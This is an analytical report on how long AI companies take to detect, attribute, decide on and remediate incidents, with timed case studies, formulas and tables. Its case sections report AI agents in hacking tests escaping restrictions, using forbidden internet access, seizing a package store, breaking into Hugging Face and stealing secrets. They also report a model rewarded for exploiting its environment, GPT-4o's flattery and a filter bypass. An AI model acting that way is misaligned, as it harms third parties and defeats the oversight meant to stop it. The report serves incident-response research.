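The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Law reported the shutdown 24 hours later, so the shutdown took at most a day. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, between 18 and 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) reported the return that day in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounding the interval down to two weeks.

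O'Brien and colleagues had recommended that developers keep lists of approved users who could retain access during a restriction. Anthropic had no list that would have satisfied this order, so it cut off access for all users, although the order restricted only some. Customers could still fall back on its other models.

Whether the suspension counts as remediation depends on whether there was a harm to stop. Anthropic said nobody had told it of a bypass that led to a harmful result. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another product instead. But Anthropic was assessing its own model, and its account is nearly all that outsiders have, because the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. Suspending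 a model over a suspected weakness can also be reasonable before anyone is harmed.

The suspension is best classed as containment of a suspected weakness, and the fix was a new filter that Anthropic trained while the model was offline. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the earlier filters did. Anthropic doesn't say when the filter was ready, so it took at most 18 days to build. Anthropic spent part of those 18 days reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

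The one good measurement from this case is therefore that a provider can switch off a major model within a day. Anthropic now promises to start deploying initial measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Two of its four proposed severity criteria are how easily people can find a bypass and how easily they can turn it into an attack. Both affect how fast the harm would grow.

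### Repairs that take seconds

The shortest measured repair times come from AIR, the system that has an agent check and undo its own mistakes. Xiao and colleagues timed it on three types of agent. They measured check time, which runs from when a tool use triggers a rule until the agent decides that an incident has occurred, and response time, which covers containment and repair.

| Type of agent | Check | Response | Writing a new rule |
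|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Physical tasks in a simulation | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Using a web browser | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The agents took 17 to 38 seconds to recognise and handle an incident, and up to 90 seconds more to write a rule to prevent it from happening again. The rules worked well when the researchers ran the same set of tasks three times. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 for the simulated physical tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent.

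Written repair steps also helped. When the researchers removed them from the rules and let the agents work out their own, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated physical tasks and from 98% to 77% in the browser. Repairs took about 30% longer in both.

These times depend on rules that the researchers wrote by hand for the kinds of risk in their test sets. When they had a language model write the rules instead, detection fell to 85% for the coding agent, and some of the rules called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers judged that repair did not apply to 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, because the damage was irreversible. The repeat test reused its tasks, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds of incident.

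AIR's checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues warn against comparing their times with the days or months that companies report for whole break-ins, because their times cover single steps by one agent.

### What a partial fix is worth

A quick measure often removes only part of a harm. Suppose that word of a way to misuse a model is spreading, and the number of harmful requests doubles every six hours. The provider adds a filter that blocks 90% of them, but people keep learning of the trick at the same rate. The harm drops to a tenth and then starts doubling again, and the provider can work out how long it will take to return to its old level:

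```
time bought = T × log2(1 / share that remains)
            = 6 hours × log2(10)
            = 6 hours × 3.32
            = about 20 hours
```

Here T is the doubling time. The 90% filter gives the provider 20 hours to put a better fix in place, slightly less than OpenAI's rollback took. Blocking 99% would give 40 hours and blocking 99.9% would give 60, because each tenfold cut in what gets through adds 20 hours. If the harm doubled every three days, a 90% filter would give the provider ten days.

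Slowing the growth in harmful requests prevents fewer of them at first than the 90% filter does, but more later. The next table starts from 100 harmful requests an hour and compares the filter with a measure that blocks nothing but lengthens the doubling time to 12 hours, for example by making the trick harder to find.

| Hours after the measure | No measure | Filter blocks 90% | Growth slowed by half |
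|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,008 | 101 | 317 |
| 40 | 10,159 | 1,016 | 1,008 |
| 60 | 102,400 | 10,240 | 3,200 |

The two measures are about equal after 40 hours. A provider that expects a full fix within a day should choose the filter, and one that expects to need a week should slow the growth or do both.

Blocking the same 90% can also end an incident if the filter acts on each step of the spread. Suppose each hijacked account leads to two more, and a filter blocks 90% of the attempts to hijack new ones. Each account then leads to an average of 0.2 more, and the harm dies out. Responders should therefore check whether a filter blocks what makes the harm grow before relying on it. They should also expect the blocked share to fall as users look for ways around the filter.

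### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. O'Brien and colleagues left models whose weights anyone can download out of their framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The developer can't ban an account or switch off a server, and users can remove a filter that came with the model. Releasing a safer version doesn't replace the copies people already have, and those causing the harm have no reason to install it. The same problems arise when someone steals a closed model's weights.

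Others can still reduce the harm:

- Websites that offer the weights can take them down, which limits new copies but leaves existing ones.
- Companies that run the model for customers can ban accounts, add filters or stop offering it.
- Suppliers of computing power can refuse to serve an identified attacker.
- Likely victims can repair the weaknesses that the model exploits.

The partial-fix formula gives a rough estimate of how much time these steps gain. If hosting companies carried 70% of the harmful use and all of them blocked it, 30% would remain. If that remainder doubled every six hours, it would take about ten hours to return to the original level, provided the blocked users don't switch to their own machines.

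A released model can also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. In another scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, people use a leaked model to defeat a second company's filters. That company withdraws its own model, trains its detection systems against the leaked one and then restores service. The company can complete its response even though nobody can recall the leaked model.

A timeline for released weights should therefore list a separate time for each host and each victim, and "no end" for the model itself. An average that leaves out cases with no end will make fixes look faster than they are.

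### Measuring the effect of a fix

Someone timing a fix should record two intervals, both starting from the order to act. Time to first reduction ends when the harm per hour first falls because of something the responders did. Time to full effect ends when the harm has fallen to their target level and the fix has reached everyone it was meant for. They should set the target before the fix goes out, since it's tempting afterwards to accept whatever level the harm has reached.

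Between those two points, the most useful figure is the share of traffic on the fixed version, recorded hourly for each route customers use to reach the model. But that share can rise while the harm is still growing. This could happen, for example, if a rollback spreads evenly over 24 hours while attempts to misuse the faulty version double every six hours.

| Hours into the rollback | Traffic on the fixed version | Harm per hour, compared with the start |
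|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 15 | 63% | 2.1 |
| 18 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 24 | 100% | 0 |

The harm per hour keeps growing for 15 hours, until almost two-thirds of the traffic is on the fixed version. Responders who watched only the rollout would think at hour 12 that they had halved the harm per hour, when it had doubled. Adding the 90% filter at the start would keep it below a quarter of its starting level throughout.

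Recurrence takes longer to measure, because a quiet period may be due to chance. Suppose a fault has produced one report every three days on average. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be a 37% chance of three days without a report. The chance of nine quiet days would be only 5%, so by then it is reasonable to think the fix has had some effect. But a fix that removed only 90% of the fault would leave one report every 30 days, and nine quiet days would follow it about three times in four. Ruling out such a partial fix to the same standard would take 90 quiet days.

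Some faults can't be confirmed as fixed. Anthropic suspected the word-dropping bug had also affected Claude Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there, and reversed the change as a precaution. The same bug shows why monitoring for recurrence has to continue for a long time. Engineers had added a workaround for a similar fault in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then began to affect users.

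### Timed rollback drills

A company can time a rollback before it needs one. Engineers add a harmless marker to a new version, such as a distinctive code in the record of each answer, and release it as usual. Someone then orders a rollback at an hour that the team doesn't know in advance, and monitoring software counts the answers that still carry the marker. An invented drill might go like this:

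```
minute 0      order to roll back
minute 20     first servers return to the earlier version
minute 90     half the marked answers have gone
minute 400    99% have gone on the company's own service
hour 52       99% have gone at the slowest cloud partner
```

The time to first reduction is 20 minutes. The time to full effect is under seven hours for the company's own customers and more than two days for some others, so the company should report both.

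The drill should use normal traffic, because OpenAI's rollback took a day partly because the company needed to keep a busy service stable. Some drills should go back several versions, since an old version may no longer work with the software around it and may bring back faults that engineers have since repaired. Customers with critical systems should take part to find out whether their products still work on the earlier model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on such fallbacks beforehand and writing the developer's right to restrict a model into its contracts.

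They also advise training staff to handle unforeseen problems, with temporary measures to use during the investigation. There is a little evidence that this helps. They cite Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said preparation cut red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot after user complaints.

Like rehearsed decisions, drills will tend to be faster than real fixes, here because the team already has a working version to return to and knows which change to undo. Their results are still useful for choosing a fix. If the full rollback takes 52 hours in a drill and a filter would hold a fast-growing harm below its present level for only 20 hours, the company should plan to suspend the model at the slowest cloud partner while the rollback finishes.

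## Turning a few incidents into estimates

A company that has timed several incidents will want a typical figure for each stage. The average is usually a poor one, because a few incidents last far longer than the rest and pull it up.

Suppose a company detected ten incidents after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 20 and 200 days (invented figures). The mean is 25 days, although the company detected nine of the ten sooner than that. Without the longest case, the mean would be under six days. The median, the middle of the list, is 4.5 days and would still be 4.5 if the longest case had taken 2,000 days.

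The median describes an ordinary incident but not the ones that may do most of the damage. Here, one incident accounts for 79% of the days of undetected harm. If each of those days causes about the same loss, the mean is the right figure for estimating total losses. For most other purposes, the company should report the median and a high percentile, such as the time within which it detects 90% of incidents.

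Few AI companies have published enough cases to estimate a high percentile. About one time in three, a sample of ten incidents will contain none that reaches the true 90th percentile. A sample needs 29 incidents to have a 95% chance of including one that does. With fewer, it is better to list the longest cases individually. Ten incidents are enough for a rough median. If they are a fair sample, there is a 98% chance that the true median lies between the second-shortest and second-longest times, which here are 2 and 20 days.

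Adding the medians of separate stages also doesn't give the median total time. Suppose four incidents each lasted 13 days. In each one, three stages took one day and the other took ten, but the slow stage was different every time. The median for every stage is one day, so the medians add up to four days, although every incident took 13. A company should therefore also report the median of the totals.

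### How many incidents it takes to see an improvement

Managers also use average response times to judge whether a new tool has helped. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Štěpán Davidovič of Google tested whether these averages can show that. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) He used outage data from three companies to simulate two groups of incidents, then shortened every incident in one group by 10% to create a real improvement. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for mean time to repair.

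| Company | Mean looked worse despite the improvement | Mean improved by at least 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38% of simulations | 49% |
| B | 40% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 64% |

Company C had the most incidents, 609 in 2019 against 173 and 103 for the others, according to slides by Nash. Even so, its average moved in the wrong direction one time in five. Davidovič also found that the average can improve when nothing has changed, and that the median and the 95th percentile work poorly too.

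*Measuring Incident Duration*, an independent analysis, examines how many incidents are needed to detect an improvement. It uses the geometric mean, which gives very long incidents less weight than an ordinary average does, and simulates outages with a median length of 70 minutes. It counts an improvement as detected only if chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Incidents before and after the change | Real improvement | How often the comparison detected it |
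|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 and 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 and 100 | 50% | 98% |

At 100 incidents a year, an organisation would need 80 years of data to detect a 10% improvement reliably. On the same assumptions, comparing ten incidents before a change with ten after would detect only a cut of about 80% or more, and would still miss an 80% cut one time in five. AI incidents probably vary more than one company's outages, so even more data is likely to be needed. Eighty organisations could instead pool a year of data each, but AI companies would first have to agree on when to start and stop each measurement.

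### Incidents that nobody has found yet

Lists of AI incidents often leave out the longest cases. Suppose half of all harms are detected after 10 days and the other half after 200. A record of harms that began in the last 100 days can contain only the first kind. The mean detection time in that record will be 10 days, but the true mean is 105. Collecting more incidents from the same 100 days would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

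A company could instead list every harm it discovered in the last 100 days, whenever the harm began. The list would include some of the 200-day cases, but too few if harms are becoming more common. If the number of new harms doubles every 100 days, the 200-day cases discovered today began when harms were a quarter as common as they are now. The average would be about 50 days.

Recording harms by discovery date also penalises companies that search hard for them. Anthropic's search in July 2026 found an intrusion from April, which added a detection time of at least 84 days to its record. Its average detection time would look better if it had never searched.

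### Correcting for late discoveries

The first remedy is to group incidents by the month or quarter in which they began. The second is to keep each group open for at least as long as the slowest detection so far. If Anthropic had closed its April group at the end of June, the record would have contained no intrusions.

Waiting means the figures are always old. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, and they use older groups of accidents to estimate how many claims are still to come. The table below applies this method to invented data on harms recorded up to the end of September.

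| Harms that began in | Found in the same quarter | Found one quarter later | Found two quarters later | Found so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| April–June | 15 | 9 | Not yet known | 24 | 30 |
| July–September | 20 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 20 | 40 |

In the first two groups, the number of known harms rose by 60% in the quarter after they began. In the first group it then rose by another 25%. Applying the same increases to the newer groups gives estimated totals of 30 and 40. The number of harms looks steady in the raw record, but in the estimates it appears to have doubled in six months.

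The estimate assumes that harms are still found as quickly as before. If a new monitor now finds harms in weeks instead of months, the estimate of 40 is too high. The method also leaves out harms that nobody ever finds. The 25% increase is based on only four late discoveries.

### When the onset is unknown

Some incidents have no known start. If a company's logs go back 90 days and the oldest entries already show the intruder, it should record a detection time of "at least 90 days". *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, describes malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, much longer than the 90 days for which companies commonly keep logs (Kutscher, 2026).

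Leaving out incidents that outlast the logs would make detection look faster, because these incidents are usually long. A median can include them. If five detection times are 1, 3, 8, 30 and at least 90 days, the median is 8 days whatever the exact length of the last, but the mean can't be calculated without it.

The same approach works when the onset date is disputed or known only to the month. Three of the cases described earlier are break-ins by AI agents during hacking tests.

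| Case | Shortest defensible detection time | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests (Hugging Face) | Under a day | 68 days |
| Google's tests | About 60 days | About 90 days |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest intrusion | 84 days | 113 days |

The median is between about 60 and 90 days, whichever onset date one accepts for the Hugging Face case. But the table has only three cases, and it can't include break-ins that nobody has discovered.

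### The largest set of AI incidents

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used far more data. It compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, collected between June 2020 and February 2024, with incidents in the company's other cloud services. The finding mentioned earlier, that people reported 38.3% of incidents, comes from this study.

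| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents reported by monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Mean time to mitigate, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of human reports to immature services and monitors. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software.

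The study gives no detection times. Microsoft's policy also kept the actual mitigation times confidential, so readers can compare the two means but can't convert them into hours. By these figures, mitigation took 1.72 times as long for AI services, though the study elsewhere gives the ratio as 1.83.

Low-severity incidents took much longer to mitigate than the others because engineers often left them unresolved, so the mean time to mitigate partly measures how long staff chose to postpone minor problems. The study also excludes incidents that were still open, which tends to leave out some of the longest.

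Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor had reported them than when a person had. A monitor's report often includes the name of the failing service and a link to instructions for fixing it. About 9% of monitor-reported incidents had to move to a different team, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported. Poor monitoring can therefore slow down tracing and repair as well as detection.

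The study measures outages more than harm to people. Of the high-severity incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusion can be fast and available, so monitors that check speed and availability would not detect the problem.

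### How long intruders go unnoticed

Ordinary computer security has a longer record. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as IT workers.

Mandiant (2026) says the median rose to 14 days largely because a group of intruders stayed hidden for a long time, often in network devices that most security software doesn't watch. Over the same period, the share of organisations that first noticed the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52%. A change in the mix of cases can therefore raise the overall median even while many victims get better at detection, so an AI company should keep separate figures for misuse, malfunction and agentic harm.

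The 60 to 90 days for the three AI test break-ins is four to six times Mandiant's median. That doesn't show that AI companies are slower than other organisations, because Mandiant's figures cover only victims who bring it in. Mandiant also counts cases by when it investigated them, so its figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

### The public-health target

Public-health agencies have a simple alternative to averages, the 7-1-7 target. Health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day and complete the early response within another 7 days. The early response has seven actions, including sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory and informing the public.

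Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda.

| Stage | Target | Median | Range | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 0–157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 0–24 days | 71% |
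| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 0–72 days | 49% |
| All three | | | | 27% |

Counting successes solves several problems with averages. The 157-day detection counts as only one failure, so it doesn't skew the result. An outbreak whose early response is incomplete on day eight is already a failure and can be counted before it ends. But the target can't account for undetected outbreaks, and a detection on day 8 counts the same as one on day 157.

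The researchers also asked the officials involved what had delayed each stage, and at which level of the health system. Of the 41 obstacles to detection, 61% were in communities and health facilities, and the most common was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Obstacles to notification and response were most often at the district and state levels. In 80% of cases, officials began some part of the response within a day of notification, so the slow part was usually completing all seven actions, which a single figure for response time would not have shown.

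Later assessments show that the weakest stage varies by country. In Liberia, 82% of 134 events had an obstacle to response and 57% had an obstacle to detection, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*. Cambodia met the response target in 86% of 58 events but the detection target in only 62%, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*. Cambodia's median response took one day and its longest took 101 days.

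Estimates also depend on how researchers choose the events. In *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026) set out to cover every qualifying event that Thailand recorded over 18 months. Half of the 1,435 events met the full target, compared with 27% in the five-country study. Thailand may have responded faster, but the two percentages aren't comparable because officials in the five-country study picked events to represent their countries' main risks.

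### What an AI version would need

An AI version would need a rule for when a harm emerges. In public health, the clock starts when the first patient has symptoms if the disease is new to an area, or when cases rise above a set level if the disease is always present. For AI, the clock could similarly start with an agent's first forbidden action, the release of a faulty update or, for diffuse harms such as psychological distress, a rise above the normal level. Sidhu and colleagues found that no such rule has general agreement.

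An AI version of 7-1-7 would need separate targets for attribution and decision, which 7-1-7 counts as part of the response. Early actions could include preserving the logs, containing the harm, identifying the account and warning the people affected. Each action should have its own date, so that reviewers can see which one delayed the others.

Seven days would be far too long for fast harms, since a harm that doubles every six hours doubles 28 times in a week. It would make more sense to base targets on how fast each class of harm can grow, with hours for an agent that breaks into other systems and perhaps weeks for a slight decline in the quality of a model's answers.

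The target would also have to apply to every incident that meets a fixed standard. If companies applied it only to incidents they chose to disclose, they could improve their scores by not disclosing the ones they handled slowly. Sidhu and colleagues recommend standard monitoring and reporting, and point out that some other high-risk industries routinely record near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

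Collecting the dates requires trained staff. Thailand built a database, gave regional staff three days of training and had eight consultants check every event in the study. Its officials still complained that they lacked standard data sources and guidelines for particular diseases. An outside body would need to check the dates for AI incidents, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own logs.

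### Using drills alongside real incidents

Planted incidents, tabletop exercises and rollback drills avoid some of these problems, because the organisers know when each one started and how many there were. A company can also run far more drills than it has real incidents. If drill times vary about as much as outage times do, 100 drills before a change and 100 after it would almost always be enough to detect a halving of response times.

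Staff respond faster when they know a drill is coming. This matters more for predicting how long a real response will take than for measuring change. If forewarning halves response times both before and after a new monitor is installed, the drills will still show the right percentage improvement, even though every measured time is too short.

A company can estimate the effect of forewarning by announcing some drills and keeping others secret from everyone who will respond. If the announced drills take a median of 20 minutes and the secret ones two hours, the 20-minute figure is a poor guide to how long the response to a real incident on a Saturday night would take.

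Drills and real incidents need separate medians. If a company combined 40 drills that staff detected within two hours with five real incidents, the median would be under two hours even if every real incident took weeks to detect. Results from a small number of drills are also uncertain. A team that catches all 20 planted incidents could still be missing up to one in seven incidents of the same kind.

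## Which stage takes longest for misuse, malfunction and agentic harms

The table below lists the dated cases, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The letter after each time shows how certain it is. A means published dates fix both the start and end, B means one of them is vague or disputed, and C means the time is inferred from how the case unfolded.

| Class | Case | How the harm grew | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Remediation | Longest stage |
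|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | GTG-1002 espionage | Steadily, target by target | Unknown | Almost none (C) | Unknown | Ten days for all the accounts found (B) | Unknown |
| Misuse | Grok's sexualised images | Rose to a peak | Almost none (C) | Almost none (C) | About ten days, including the fix (B) | Included in the decision | Decision |
| Misuse | Released weights | No dated case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No end for the model itself (C) | Unknown |
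| Malfunction | ChatGPT error messages | Steadily | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At most 25 minutes (B) | Unknown |
| Malfunction | GPT-4o's flattery | Steadily | 3 days (A) | None needed (C) | Hours (B) | 1 to 2 days (A) | Detection |
| Malfunction | Claude's routing bug | Steadily, then a jump | About 3 weeks (B) | None needed (C) | Unknown | Up to 14 days (A) | Detection |
| Agentic | July break-in, OpenAI's response | In a burst | Under 1 to 68 days (B) | About a day or less (B) | Under 6 hours to 54 days (B) | 1 to 10 days (B) | Disputed |
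| Agentic | July break-in, Hugging Face's response | In a burst | 43 to 58 hours (B) | About a week (B) | At most 14 hours, including containment (B) | At most 4 days (B) | Attribution |
| Agentic | Anthropic's tests, earliest intrusion | Single acts | 84 to 113 days (B) | A day at most (A) | Under a day (A) | Over 6 days to reach every victim (B) | Detection |
| Agentic | Google's tests | Single acts | About 60 to 90 days (B) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably detection |

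Detection was the longest stage in four of the nine dated cases, attribution in one and decision in one. In the other three, the longest stage is unclear. Nine cases that companies or reporters chose to publish can't show what is typical, and the Anthropic and Google cases both come from tests run with the same security firm. The table leaves out the AWS outage and the three faulty changes to Claude Code because only a total time is public for each.

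Hugging Face's response can now be timed more precisely than its first post allowed. According to noze, the last recovered action by the agents came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access. The team must therefore have noticed the intrusion at most 58 hours after the agents obtained the first data. The number of recovered actions was 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Activity fell after 11 July, so by this measure the attack did not double steadily.

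### Misuse of a hosted model

Anthropic gave no start date for the GTG-1002 campaign, so the case can't confirm that finding a misuser takes much longer than banning the account, as it seems natural to expect. Detection was the longest stage only if the campaign had run for more than ten days before Anthropic noticed it, which nobody outside the company can check.

The ban itself was the quick part, and the ten days went on finding the other accounts. When a misuser holds several accounts or opens new ones, remediation turns into a series of further detections. The following formula gives the share of the time that such a person can use the model:

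```
share of time with access = d / (d + g)

d = days before the provider finds and bans each account
g = days before the person has a new account working
```

If a provider takes five days to find each account a person misuses, and the person needs one day to replace it, the person has access 83% of the time. Halving the detection time lowers that to 71%. Making a new account take ten days to set up, for example through identity checks, lowers it to 33%. To achieve the same by detection alone, the provider would have to find accounts ten times faster. Carrying out each ban an hour sooner would hardly matter. Someone who keeps many accounts open, as the networks that copied Claude's answers did, loses access only if the provider bans all the accounts together.

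The Grok case contradicts the hypothesis that detection takes longest for misuse, because the images were public and nearly all of the delay came after detection. Detection is probably still the longest stage for hidden misuse, though no published case proves it. For public misuse, the only dated case suggests that the decision takes longest.

### Misuse of released weights

No dated case involves a model with released weights, so any conclusion about such models is based on reasoning. Under the definition used here, remediation is complete once the harm has stopped growing and someone has confirmed it, even if copies of the model remain on thousands of computers. If remediation required removing the model from circulation, it would never end.

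Whether a misuse harm ends depends on what the model is used to attack. If people use a released model to exploit a flaw in a common program, the harm ends when enough owners have patched the program. That time can be measured, and it depends on the victims and the software's maker, because the model's developer can do little. If people use the model to make sexualised images of strangers, no equivalent repair exists, and hosts and websites can only reduce the number of images, so the harm may never end.

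Attribution can also remain unsettled forever for released weights, since no provider has a log of who ran the model. The claim that remediation takes longest for released weights is probably right for many harms, but it rests on an argument about who can act, and no timed responses support it.

### Malfunction, sharp and diffuse

A sudden fault affects many users at once and is easy to recognise as a fault. On 11 June 2025 ChatGPT began showing more error messages at 11:50 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI rolled back, and the service recovered fully by 12:15 p.m. The source, IsDown's *ChatGPT errors (Error in message stream)* (2025), is weak. It is a page on a site that collects companies' status notices, and its heading gives the duration as five minutes, while the notice implies 25. Either way, all four stages together took less than half an hour.

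Complaints about Anthropic's routing bug didn't stand out during the three weeks when it affected 0.8% of requests. They jumped as soon as the bug became far more common, affecting 16% of requests in the worst hour.

Much of the difference is statistical. The amount of data a company needs to distinguish a rise in the complaint rate from chance is inversely proportional to the square of the rise. A fault that affects 16% of answers raises complaints 20 times as much as one that affects 0.8%, so the smaller fault needs about 400 times as many answers to detect. If an hour of traffic is enough to detect the larger fault, the smaller one takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. This calculation assumes that users complain at a steady rate, which they do not, but it suggests that detection can take weeks even without negligence.

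Psychological harm from chatbots is even more diffuse. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a system's developer and operator may both be unable to see such harms, which leaves detection entirely to the people affected. Proof then takes longer than recognition. In the earlier illustration, a randomised trial needed a year and ten million users to produce only suggestive evidence. No company has published the dates of such a case from onset to fix, so the hypothesis that recognition and proof take longest is well supported by arithmetic but has almost no support from records.

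Some measurements exist for faults in ordinary infrastructure. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for the causes of faults in large computer systems. The agent reached a conclusion in about 15 minutes in the median case and 24 minutes at the 95th percentile. When it started from early alerts, before the symptoms were bad enough to open an incident for human responders, its output arrived earlier in 95% of matched incidents, by a median of roughly half an hour. In 40% of matched incidents, it produced its output before the ordinary investigation began.

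Starting sooner therefore saved about twice the length of a typical investigation. Even an instant diagnosis would have saved less time, if the matched incidents were similar to the rest. But the comparison only measures when the output was available, and the developers do not claim that engineers repaired anything sooner.

### Agentic harm: late detection or unused alerts

In Anthropic's tests, and probably in Google's, detection was the longest stage by a wide margin. OpenAI's case is harder because its staff did see signs of trouble, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Published accounts place the failure at different points:

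- OpenAI starts the incident on 8 July, but concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".
- Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) follows OpenAI in putting the heart of the attack on 8 July, with the events of May as a prelude.
- Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with the June alert and the on-call staff's judgement that the test could continue.
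- Constantin goes back to the sighting in May.
- *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, dates OpenAI's realisation to 5 July, after which the company rebuilt the store and resumed testing.

All five readings draw on the same OpenAI report, so they can't confirm one another. They differ on whether an alert that someone misjudged counts as detection. The answer depends on what the on-call staff thought, which OpenAI has not published.

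Inaction on early alerts explains this case at least as well as slow detection does. It may also explain the other cases better than it appears to, because only OpenAI's timeline is detailed enough to include alerts that led to no action. Anthropic and Google may have had no such alerts, or may not have listed them.

### The longest stage and the one most worth shortening

A harm may grow mostly during a stage other than the longest one, as OpenAI's response shows. The next table uses 26 May as the onset and the June alert as detection.

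| Stage | Length | Rank by length | What the agents did during it | Rank by value of shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 32 days | 1 | Used forbidden internet access; took control of the package store | 2 |
| Attribution | Under a day | 4 | Nothing of note | 4 |
| Decision | 22 days | 2 | Broke into Hugging Face; stole secrets inside OpenAI | 1 |
| Remediation | 1 to 10 days | 3 | Left behind accounts that responders had to remove | 3 |

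The decision ranks first because a lasting stop within 13 days of the June alert would have spared Hugging Face. Detection ranks second because noticing sooner could have cut short the training that rewarded the research model for exploiting its surroundings.

The runs stopped because of a new alert on 19 July rather than the June alert, so the rule that an hour saved is worth the same at any stage does not hold here. If the June alert had come ten days earlier and received the same answer, the runs would still have stopped on 19 July.

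The ranking is different for Hugging Face. Its longest stage was attribution, at about a week, but the agents were already out of its systems, so identifying the agents sooner would not have protected those systems. Shortening the two days before it noticed the agents would have helped much more. OpenAI, however, would have gained from faster attribution. If the two companies had matched their evidence by 17 July, when they first spoke, OpenAI could have stopped its agents before the thefts of 19 July.

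### How robust the verdicts are

In OpenAI's case, more than one event could count as the onset, and more than one alert could count as the detection. Each cell below gives the detection time, the time from detection to the first stopped runs, and the longer of the two.

| Onset | May sighting counts | 27 June alert counts | 5 July alert counts | Only 19 July alert counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 26 May | Under 1 day, 54 days: decision | 32 days, 22 days: detection | 40 days, 14 days: detection | 54 days, 6 hours: detection |
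| Control of the store, 26 June | Not possible | About 1 day, 22 days: decision | 9 days, 14 days: decision | 23 days, 6 hours: detection |
| New way out, 8 July | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | 11 days, 6 hours: detection |
| First data from Hugging Face, 11 July | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | 8 days, 6 hours: detection |

Detection is longer than the decision in six of the nine cells, but this count doesn't settle which stage took longest, because some cells are much more reasonable than others. If only the 19 July alert counts, detection is longer than the decision whatever the onset, though in the last row remediation could be longer than either, since it may have taken ten days. If the June alert counts, the decision is longer only if the harm began after 5 June. Readers who count the forbidden internet access in May as harm will therefore blame the monitors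 for the longer delay, while those who think the harm began with control of the package store will blame the staff.

The findings on malfunction are fragile too. Detecting GPT-4o's problem took three days counted from the start of the release, but counted from its completion it took two, the same as the rollback took after OpenAI recognised the problem. For Claude's routing bug, counting the first complaints as detection shortens that stage to days, and the rollout of the fix, at up to 14 days, becomes the longest. The finding for Anthropic's test intrusions is the most secure, because another stage would have been longer only if the review had begun within about a week of the first intrusion.

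Halving the doubling time changes what would happen in a faster repeat of an incident, but not how long each stage took in the original. In the earlier illustration, someone notices a harm at 64 cases, and the three later stages together take three days.

| Doubling time | Detection time | Later stages | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 18 days | 3 days | 128 |
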